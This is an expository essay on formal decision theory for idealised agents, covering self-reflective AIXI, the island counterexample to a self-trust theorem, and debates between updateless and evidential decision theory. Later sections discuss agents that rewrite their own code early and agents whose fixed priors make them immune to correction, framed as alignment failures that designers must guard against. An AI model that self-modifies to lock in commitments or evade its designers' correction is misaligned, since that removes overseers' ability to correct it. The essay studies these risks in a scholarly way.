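Self-reflective AIXI, which Wyeth proposed in July 2025, handles the robot's problem without recalculating anything. The post calls it "AEDT w.r.t. rOSI", short for action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction. Its beliefs are a single mixture $\xi$ over all the histories, actions included, that machines with a reflective oracle can generate. After a history $h$, at time $t$, it chooses

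$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a Q_\xi(h,a),\qquad Q_\xi(h,a):=\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;ha\Big]$$

where the discount factors $\gamma_i$ set how much each reward counts. The agent conditions on its current action and leaves everything after that to $\xi$, including its own later actions. Suppose one more action remains after the next percept, and call the history at that point $h'$. AIXI and self-reflective AIXI value $h'$ differently:

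$$\text{AIXI: }\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\qquad\qquad\text{self-reflective AIXI: }\sum_{a'}\xi(a'\mid h')\,Q_\xi(h',a')$$

AIXI assumes that it will take the best action, whereas self-reflective AIXI averages over the actions it predicts it might take. At the door of the hot room, after enough experience, self-reflective AIXI assigns probability 0.7 to holding on, so it values that room at 0.7 and goes to the cool one.

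The rule still assumes that the agent controls its current action, which may be false. Wyeth considers two kinds of corruption where this does no harm. In an "out-of-control" situation, the action carried out does not depend on the choice at all, so every choice is equally good. In a "noisy" situation with $|A|$ possible actions, each action the agent did not choose has the same small probability $\delta$ of replacing the one it did. If $Q(b)$ is the value of carrying out action $b$, then choosing $a$ is worth

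$$\delta\sum_b Q(b)+(1-|A|\delta)\,Q(a)$$

The first term is the same for every choice. As long as $\delta$ is below $1/|A|$, the second term is largest for the action with the highest value, so the agent should choose as if there were no noise.

But if the controls are swapped, so that the body always does $a_2$ when the agent chooses $a_1$ and vice versa, hardened AIXI learns to choose $a_2$ when it wants $a_1$. Self-reflective AIXI goes on choosing $a_1$. Wyeth finds this reasonable, because a decision theory should tell an agent which action to want if it has control. It is still a real disadvantage compared with hardened AIXI, since a robot running self-reflective AIXI would never correct for crossed wires.

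Wyeth also gives a more general result, in which the agent's estimates converge to the true values and its choices then become nearly optimal. The result assumes that a machine with the reflective oracle can compute the environment, the policy and the corruption, and that the corruption always leaves every action some fixed minimum chance of happening. Wyeth admits to "smuggling in a free exploration rate" here, because the corruption makes the agent try every action.

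An agent that can read its own source code might become almost certain of its next decision, and so have to evaluate actions it is almost sure it won't take. The conditional probabilities always exist, because $\xi$ assigns every finite history a positive probability. How the agent behaves as some of those probabilities approach zero is an open problem.

### One mixture or two

Self-AIXI also optimises only its current action, but it has separate mixtures for its policy and its environment. Wyeth expected this separation to matter, but found that it makes little difference with a reflective oracle. Let $\zeta$ be the mixture over policies, $\psi$ the mixture over environments, and $\psi^\zeta$ the distribution over histories they produce together. Wyeth's Observation 1 is that $\xi$ and $\psi^\zeta$ are equal up to a constant factor.

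The argument has two halves. One machine can take actions from $\zeta$ and percepts from $\psi$ in turn, so $\psi^\zeta$ is among the hypotheses in $\xi$, and $\xi$ is at least some fixed fraction of it. In the other direction, one can split $\xi$ into a policy, which predicts each action from the history, and an environment, which predicts each percept. Each half belongs to the matching class, with prior weights $\omega(\xi)$ and $w(\xi)$. Multiplying the two gives

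$$\psi^\zeta\;\ge\;w(\xi)\,\omega(\xi)\,\xi$$

The split requires the oracle because, as Meulemans and colleagues note, the conditional probabilities of a lower semicomputable distribution need not be lower semicomputable. The same argument therefore doesn't work for joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter had already shown that joint AIXI's predictor can fail.

Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. For example, if a copy of the agent always matches its move, Self-AIXI can learn an environment in which its own move causes the copy's. The two agents may still behave differently for a long time. Evidence can separate their beliefs by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous, and it matters most for actions the agent has rarely tried.

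### Sink or swim

Doubt about one's own future actions helps the robot because the doubt is justified. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, where it is not. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Let staying be worth 0.5, crossing 1 and drowning 0. If the agent gives probability $p$ to swimming once it is in the water, then

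$$Q(\text{jump})=p\times1+(1-p)\times0=p$$

and it jumps only if $p$ is above 1/2. Suppose that $p$ is 0.4. The agent stays on the island and gets 0.5. Had it jumped, it would have compared swimming with sinking and swum. But it never jumps, so it never gets the evidence that would raise $p$.

This resembles the reluctance to explore that *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* addresses with Thompson sampling. In that paper the feared trap is in the environment, but on the island it is the agent's own next decision.

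AIXI would jump because it plans to swim and assumes it will. It would also walk into the hot room, for the same reason. In both cases, the agent takes a first step and then a second one that it might get wrong. Any agent that assumes it controls both steps will choose correctly in the island case but wrongly in the robot case. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be "inherent tradeoffs" between trusting one's plans and allowing for corruption.

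The island is also a problem for the proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. Besides requiring the agent's policy to be in the class it learns from, Catt and colleagues assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy". Let $\Delta(h)$ be the shortfall after history $h$, meaning the best achievable value minus the value of the policy in question, both judged by $\psi$. The assumption is that, from some time on,

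$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\psi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. The left side is the shortfall after the worst possible next action, and the right side involves only the actions the agent really takes. If a policy is also within $\beta$ of the best it could do by changing one action, its total shortfall is below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$. As Self-AIXI learns to predict itself, $\beta$ goes to zero and takes the shortfall with it.

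In the island example, the policy to test is the agent's prediction of its own actions. If staying ends the game, the shortfall is zero after staying and $1-0.4=0.6$ after jumping. No $\alpha$ makes 0.6 smaller than a multiple of zero. The assumption amounts to the agent knowing, without ever having jumped, that it would swim. Wyeth objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion".

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except for some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a policy class for Self-AIXI in August 2025 but did not address the assumption, noting that nobody had shown it to hold for any pair of classes. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture that November. They consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps $k$ and predict their own actions after that, with Self-AIXI as the case $k=1$. For every $k$ they find a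 computable environment, and a universal computer to define simplicity, for which the agent never becomes optimal even by its own beliefs. They choose the computer so that the agent is almost certain it will go "up", even after a run of $k$ "downs", so it can plan that run but does not expect to continue it. They credit Wyeth's post with pointing out the failure at about the same time, though without a rigorous proof.

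They also prove that agents do converge if they plan ever further ahead, with ever smaller errors. An agent that plans two steps ahead would jump off the island, but it would also go back into the hot room, so a longer horizon loses some of the protection of one-step planning.

### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth hoped for a more transparent condition than the one Catt and colleagues used: the agent only has to be confident that it will go on following its own decision rule. Let the true environment $\mu$ be deterministic. The self-trust theorem was that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that if

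$$\xi\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S}$$

then self-reflective AIXI's policy $\pi_S$ is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in $\mu$. The condition means that the agent starts out almost certain of both its environment and its own policy. The hoped-for lesson was that an agent that makes the best choice at each step, and expects to go on doing so, does nearly as well as one that plans everything in advance. Unlike AIXI, it could still change its mind if its actions turned out to be corrupted.

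Wyeth later added a note to the post saying the theorem is "currently broken". The proof replaces the agent's estimates of later values with the best achievable ones, one step at a time. But the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, so the replacement fails. Wyeth doubts the theorem is true as stated.

The note gives no counterexample, but the island provides one that is easy to check by hand. Let $\pi$ be the policy of staying on the island and swimming if one is ever in the water. Give weight $1-\delta$ to the hypothesis that the agent follows $\pi$ in the true environment. Give the remaining $\delta$ to a hypothesis with the same environment, in which the agent jumps and then sinks nine times out of ten. The first hypothesis gives jumping probability zero, so conditioning on a jump eliminates it:

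$$P(\text{swim}\mid\text{jump})=\frac{(1-\delta)\times0+\delta\times0.1}{(1-\delta)\times0+\delta\times1}=0.1$$

Jumping therefore looks worth 0.1, and the agent stays. In the water, swimming would look worth 1 and sinking 0, so it would swim. The agent's decision rule thus produces exactly $\pi$, and the theorem's condition holds however small $\delta$ is. Yet the agent gets 0.5 when it could have had 1. A universal mixture contains infinitely many other hypotheses, but if their total share of $\delta$ is small enough, the agent's choices stay the same. An agent can be almost certain of its policy and still believe anything about histories that the policy never reaches.

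Accidental jumps would break the deadlock. If $\pi$ included a one-in-a-hundred chance of jumping by mistake, a jump would not rule out the first hypothesis. With $\delta$ at one in ten thousand, the second hypothesis would have only about 1% of the weight after a jump. The agent would then expect to swim if it jumped, so it would jump on purpose. Free exploration plays the same role in Wyeth's convergence result for corrupted actions.

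Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles, which are reflective oracles chosen to help agents cooperate, might make a repair possible. No post title on Wyeth's profile up to mid-August 2026 announces one. Soon after the July post, Wyeth wrote an allegory that retells a human life as the experience of a self-reflective AIXI, which learns, among other things, that it keeps to its plans less well when drunk or short of sleep. The allegory contains no new theorem, and it links to the broken proof to support its claim that such an agent ends up behaving almost optimally.

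In *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior* (August 2025), Chiang and Wyeth prove a result about prediction rather than action. They study "sleeping experts", predictors that make forecasts only at certain times, and show that the reflective-oracle mixture predicts any sequence almost as well as a team of such experts taking turns. The extra error is at most about the number of bits needed to describe the experts and when they switch. This bound applies only to the sequence that actually occurs, so an agent that stays on its island forever can predict that sequence perfectly and still be wrong about what it would do in the water.

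Even if the theorem had held, someone would have had to make the agent trust itself by raising the prior weight of one hypothesis, a method Wyeth calls clumsy. Wyeth would rather build in this kind of knowledge in the form of logical statements, and sees a loose connection to research on tiling, the property of an agent that does not want to replace its own decision rule.

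## Updateless decision theory and the limits of consistency

An agent that can predict its own later choices may want to bind them in advance. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced on LessWrong in 2009, would make that unnecessary, because an agent that follows it does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before seeing its evidence.

Wyeth illustrates the idea with a coin. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips it and offers the agent 10 dollars if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays 1,000 dollars, but only to an agent that would have refused the 10 on tails. For a fair coin, the two policies are worth this much before the flip:

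$$\text{refuse: }\tfrac12\times1000+\tfrac12\times0=500\qquad\qquad\text{take: }\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times10=5$$

If the coin lands tails, taking the money gains 10 dollars and refusing it gains nothing, because the 1,000 dollars was only on offer if the coin landed heads. An EDT agent conditions on what it has seen and takes the 10 dollars, while a UDT agent still goes by the calculation from before the flip and refuses.

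### The case for UDT

Before the flip, the EDT agent hopes it will refuse the money, but after the flip it wants to take it. *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference page, calls this dynamic inconsistency and compares it to human impatience. Someone may like $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, yet clearly prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year.

The inconsistency costs money, because over many flips agents that refuse earn an average of 500 dollars and agents that take earn an average of 5. An EDT agent that hears about the game in time would therefore rewrite its own code to refuse, or pay someone to enforce the refusal, which a UDT agent never needs to do.

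Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turn this into theorems about tiling, or not wanting to replace one's own decision rule. In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent picks a whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_p\big[u\mid\text{my policy is }\pi\big]$$

Here $u$ is utility and $p$ is the agent's prior, which it never updates. Suppose some actions rewrite the agent's code. For any policy that uses them, there is another that has the same outward behaviour but leaves the code unchanged. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so rewriting the code can never be strictly better.

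Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because one enormous calculation settles everything, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses only the response to the present observation, though it still evaluates that response using its prior. An agent that follows it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased before the second, and gets 10 dollars for two greens, 5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other press, it presses red on this one too, even though two greens would earn more.

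They prove that UDT 1.0 also tiles, but under stronger assumptions. Each rewrite may change only one response, and the agent must value its best later choice at its full worth without knowing what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it.

Wyeth accepts much of this. Wyeth thinks powerful agents that can modify themselves would start acting much like UDT agents in their future decisions. Defenders of UDT then ask why anyone should build an agent that updates if it would immediately choose to stop updating.

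### Wyeth's objection

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Wyeth answers by returning to the reasons for wanting consistency. Coherence arguments try to show that an agent with inconsistent beliefs or preferences will harm itself. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, so it spends $1.20 to win $1.00. The physicist Richard Cox instead derived the laws of probability from the requirement that beliefs about related things fit together. Bayes' rule extends this consistency over time by specifying how new evidence should change beliefs.

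People disagree about how much these arguments prove. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a standard theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from axioms about preferences without any reference to exploitation. People invoke the threat of losing money only when they argue for the axioms. Wyeth's objection doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, since Wyeth thinks consistency is a good standard and objects to how far UDT takes it.

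The next premise is that consistency does not make a prior true. A prior that captures nothing about reality is a set of mistaken beliefs. For Bayesians, evidence usually corrects the mistakes. In an earlier post, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?*, Wyeth cites theorems showing that people who start from different priors tend to agree quickly. Even an ordinary Bayesian agent can stay wrong if its errors keep it from gathering the evidence it needs, like the swimmer who never leaves the island. But Wyeth thinks reasonable priors eventually converge in practice.

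UDT removes that safeguard because the agent keeps judging policies by its old prior. Wyeth spent a week at a conference asking updateless decision theorists how old that prior should be and found no agreement. On the strongest view, the agent should honour commitments it would have made before it existed, in case someone reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point it would have known nothing about the universe beyond what pure reason can establish.

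A milder version starts from the agent's creation, or from shortly afterwards, when it knows some basic facts. Wyeth asks why the agent doesn't simply make its commitments at that moment. It can't think through every possible commitment at once, so it has to work some of them out later and honour them retroactively. This makes UDT partly a theory about limited computation. In Dai's version, the agent should therefore defer to its earlier beliefs about mathematics as well as those about the world. Wyeth objects that a single early mistake in mathematics could then commit the agent to a bad strategy permanently.

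### Can an updateless agent learn?

An obvious reply is that a policy gives a response to every possible observation, so an updateless agent can behave differently after seeing different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory prompted Dai's work, made this point in another discussion, saying that for an updateless agent, learning just means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. The researcher he was answering agreed, but added that the prior still determines which information the agent may react to, and that this will differ between priors.

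Demski and colleagues show where the limit lies using counterfactual mugging, a problem related to Wyeth's coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 10 dollars on heads. In their variant, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and the agent watches some practice flips first.

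Suppose a UDT agent sees the coin land heads in 99 of 100 practice flips. If Omega bases its payment on what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent uses them to estimate the coin's bias. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, so the agent refuses. But if Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent pays after seeing the same flips, because the average coin is fair.

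The general rule comes from splitting the value of a choice $\phi$ across the possible observations $o$:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[u\mid\phi]=\sum_o p(o\mid\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_p[u\mid\phi,o]$$

If the choice affects neither how likely the observations are nor what happens under observations the agent hasn't made, every other term stays fixed, and the best choice is the one an updating agent would make. A UDT agent with a poor prior about mushrooms will still learn which ones are poisonous.

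The reply fails when the prior links a choice here to a payoff somewhere else. Suppose the prior gives probability $q$ to a world where Omega pays 1,000 dollars to any agent that would give up 10 in the actual world. The agent can see that it is in the actual world. It gives up the 10 anyway as long as

$$1000\,q>10\,(1-q)$$

which holds whenever $q$ is above about 1%. If $q$ ought to have been one in a million, nothing the agent sees will help. Its observations determine which part of the policy it carries out, while the weights that selected the policy stay the same. Wyeth's objection is therefore too broad if it means that UDT agents can't learn, but it is right about cases like this one.

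An imaginary interlocutor in *In defense of open minded UDT* answers that an agent has only its own prior by which to judge that prior wrong. A commenter there was unsure that priors are merely subjective and thought that working out what they should contain is a philosophical problem. That may be so, but an engineer would have to solve it before switching the agent on.

Mathematical errors are harder to excuse, and the defenders largely agree with Wyeth on this point. An agent that hasn't had time to think can believe almost anything about mathematics, and Demski and colleagues call its prior "terrible". They would like the agent to act as if it had updated on its later calculations whenever that helps, as it does with the practice flips. They do not yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking.

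### Action, policy and agent theory

Wyeth suspects that people overlook the danger because they think about policies in the abstract, and that it becomes obvious when one imagines building a robot. This distinction runs through *Meta-theory of rationality*, the sequence of posts to which the objection belongs. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth argues that people use the name "decision theory" for different subjects:

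- Action theory is about the best action for an agent walled off from the rest of the world. CDT belongs here, and AIXI is arguably the general solution.
- Policy theory is about the best policy when the environment may know the policy and react to it, as Omega does. Wyeth knows of no general solution and no practical application.
- Agent theory is about the best agent to build in a physical world, including the limits of its hardware. It has no general solution either.

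Wyeth thinks the answer to Newcomb's problem, whether to take one box or two, depends on what one assumes. Wyeth would take only the closed box, because there is about a 50% chance of being the predictor's simulation, in which case the choice affects what goes in the box. If Wyeth knew this was not a simulation, Wyeth would take both. But someone designing an agent for a world full of such predictors should build one that takes only the closed box.

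Abram Demski rejects this division of labour in *Coherent care* (2026), where he treats the levels as perspectives on a single subject. He sees an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose, so he thinks good advice should not set those decisions against each other. He proposes to judge a decision procedure by putting it into a problem and measuring its average performance. By that standard, an agent should pay Omega in counterfactual mugging, and the agent that takes the 10 dollars in Wyeth's example makes a mistake.

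Demski's standard requires "calibration", which means that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities in the problem. He defends this because it seems unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then blame it for a wrong answer. But Wyeth's objection is about agents whose priors are wrong, so the argument for UDT is strongest where the objection doesn't apply. Demski acknowledges that a UDT agent has to bring its own prior, since the problem doesn't supply one, and that this is a real drawback. He also says that a more realistic theory would replace calibration with guarantees about learning.

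Demski also allows that an agent can reasonably refuse to pay Omega. The agent may be unsure what it ought to care about, and one thing it might care about is how things go in the real world rather than in one that could have existed. Demski has not fully worked this out, but the idea is close to the position Wyeth reached in July 2025.

### Son of EDT

Wyeth's own alternative is to apply EDT to the choice of a policy. The agent uses everything it knows now to find the policy that would be the best news from here on, then binds itself to that policy. LessWrong users call what such an agent turns itself into "Son of EDT". Wyeth considers it roughly equivalent to one of the two ways Everitt and colleagues extended EDT to sequential decisions.

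If this agent hears about Omega's game before the flip, it commits to refusing the 10 dollars and does as well as a UDT agent. If it learns that the coin landed tails before it hears about the game, it takes the money. Wyeth thinks we can reasonably ask only that an agent succeed on problems it could anticipate.

Wyeth calls the whole scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle" and acknowledges several faults. An agent that can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation might do so while it still knows almost nothing, and would then be stuck with an ignorant prior, like a UDT agent. It may do somewhat better with mathematics, because each time it rewrites itself, it can use all the mathematics it has worked out so far. EDT also does not tile, so the agent might go through increasingly strange modifications and end up with a policy nobody understands.

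In the theory's defence, Wyeth says that giving a newborn agent the means to modify itself is unsafe under any decision theory. That is fair, but it means the engineers, not the theory, must keep the agent from committing too early. Wyeth also raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that there is no useful unified theory of rationality, in which case researchers would have to analyse the important problems one at a time.

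### The designer's point of view

In July 2025 Wyeth restated the objection without relying on mistakes about mathematics, so that it would apply even to agents with unlimited computation. The new version starts from the fact that an agent's designers live in a particular universe and already know a lot about it. A UDT agent with a very broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, may give up resources in that universe in return for benefits in universes its designers know are not theirs, which Wyeth describes as paying a tax to imaginary worlds.

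This objection applies only when the designers already know how the coin landed. If Omega will flip it next week, the designers are as ignorant as the agent, and they should want it to pay the 10 dollars. If the coin landed tails last week and the designers know it, an agent that pays is throwing away their money. Wyeth also asks what happens if Omega keeps coming back to demand another 10 dollars over the same flip. Wyeth and the defenders of UDT agree about future flips but disagree about whether to undo updates that somebody has already made. Wyeth wants agents to keep updating at least until they are smarter and know more than we do.

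Wyeth expects agents that stop updating too early to lose out to agents that learn about the universe they are in. If an agent that had stopped too early became powerful, Wyeth would consider that an alignment failure, because evidence would never override the agent's prior and its designers would keep suffering the consequences. Accepting UDT ourselves would help only if our priors were almost identical to the agent's. Wyeth partly blames AIXI theory for encouraging people to think about agents that do well on average across all environments. Wyeth thinks Hutter avoided this mistake by proving that agents come to perform well in the true environment.

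Designers can keep an agent updating in two ways. They can deny it any means of modifying itself until it reaches about human intelligence. This needs no new theory, but it works only as long as the designers actually control what the agent can do. The agent would not tile, but Wyeth thinks that is acceptable, because an agent that can't fully trust its future self faces a real problem of embeddedness, as it does when something corrupts its actions. Alternatively, designers can try to build an agent that doesn't want to modify itself early on. It might trust only its designers to change its code, or have a prior that makes self-modification look risky, though nobody has constructed such a prior.

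Wyeth recommends that humans use a cautious version of UDT that starts from recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know at the moment. People can't commit absolutely, and they have to allow for the temptation to defect later. But the real world contains almost no problems like Newcomb's, so Wyeth thinks EDT is an excellent approximation. Failing to follow UDT probably hasn't hurt anyone so far, except perhaps people who are bad at lying about what they would do.

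### The mathematical multiverse

The tax looks different if the other universes are real. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists as a universe, and some people defend UDT as the right way to act in such a multiverse. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe this multiverse exists and suspects that its supporters are mistaking a useful way of thinking for a feature of reality.

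A commenter on the March 2025 post disagreed, though without wanting to defend UDT overall. The commenter argued that the whole multiverse has a shorter description than any particular universe inside it, because a very short program can run every possible program in turn, whereas singling out one universe takes extra information. Wyeth replied that we would still have to specify where we are in the multiverse, which cancels the saving from the shorter description. The commenter also argued that physics seems finely tuned for life, which would be strangely lucky if there were only one universe, and that we might have a moral duty to care about other universes. Wyeth doubted that physicists know enough about alternative laws to say which would rule out life.

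Wyeth then gave about a 33% chance that we live in something like this multiverse, and a chance close to, but no higher than, 67% that taking the idea seriously is a philosophical mistake a superintelligence would see through. The commenter asked how even a superintelligence could rule the multiverse out when no observation seems to count against it. Wyeth thought it might do so mostly by reasoning, using the same evidence we have. Later, Wyeth agreed that a superintelligence should take the multiverse seriously if our universe is a typical computable one, and said the discussion was "starting to shift my intuitions a bit in your direction".

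A one-in-three chance that the other universes are real is too high for an argument that needs them to be imaginary. The designer's argument doesn't need that premise if the designers care only about their own universe, as Wyeth says we do. But the argument then depends on what people value, and someone who cares about distant universes has a reason to pay.

Another commenter thought Wyeth had misdescribed UDT by treating the agent that acts as the same one that chose the policy. The commenter said that, on the usual view, the only agent is the abstract, ignorant one that chooses the policy, and whatever acts in the world is an automaton carrying it out. On that view, no agent is stubbornly ignoring what it knows. But somebody still has to decide whether to build the automaton, and that person knows more than the abstract agent. The commenter preferred to treat the person and the abstract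 agent as separate agents, with the present one deciding when to defer to the ignorant one. That would meet most of Wyeth's objection, but the commenter had no formal version that seemed satisfactory.

### Computational uncertainty

An agent is computationally uncertain when it could work something out in principle but hasn't had the time or computing power to do so. Wyeth has come to think computational uncertainty matters less for AI safety than many agent theorists believe. In a later post, Wyeth traces its importance to an old plan for building superintelligence, in which a small program that people understand would repeatedly rewrite itself. Such a program has to trust a successor whose calculations it can't predict, so it needs a theory of computational uncertainty and a proof that its values will tile, meaning that each successor will keep them.

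AI has developed differently. An AI doing engineering today would probably train a new neural network as its successor instead of editing trillions of parameters by hand. Wyeth compares this AI to a neuroscientist who has detailed readings from a brain but no time to run the best model on all of them. The neuroscientist is in much the same position as someone with cruder sensors, and she can run experiments. Wyeth also thinks the general problem is hopeless.

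This is a change in priorities and does not withdraw the objection to UDT. It weakens one practical reason for wanting agents that tile. But an EDT agent that trains its successor has the same motive as one that edits its own code, because it would still prefer a successor that refuses Omega's 10 dollars on the next flip. Wyeth hopes that if people can align the first AI engineer smarter than they are, it can align its successor by similar methods. That argument is an induction, and Wyeth notes that it still needs a base case.
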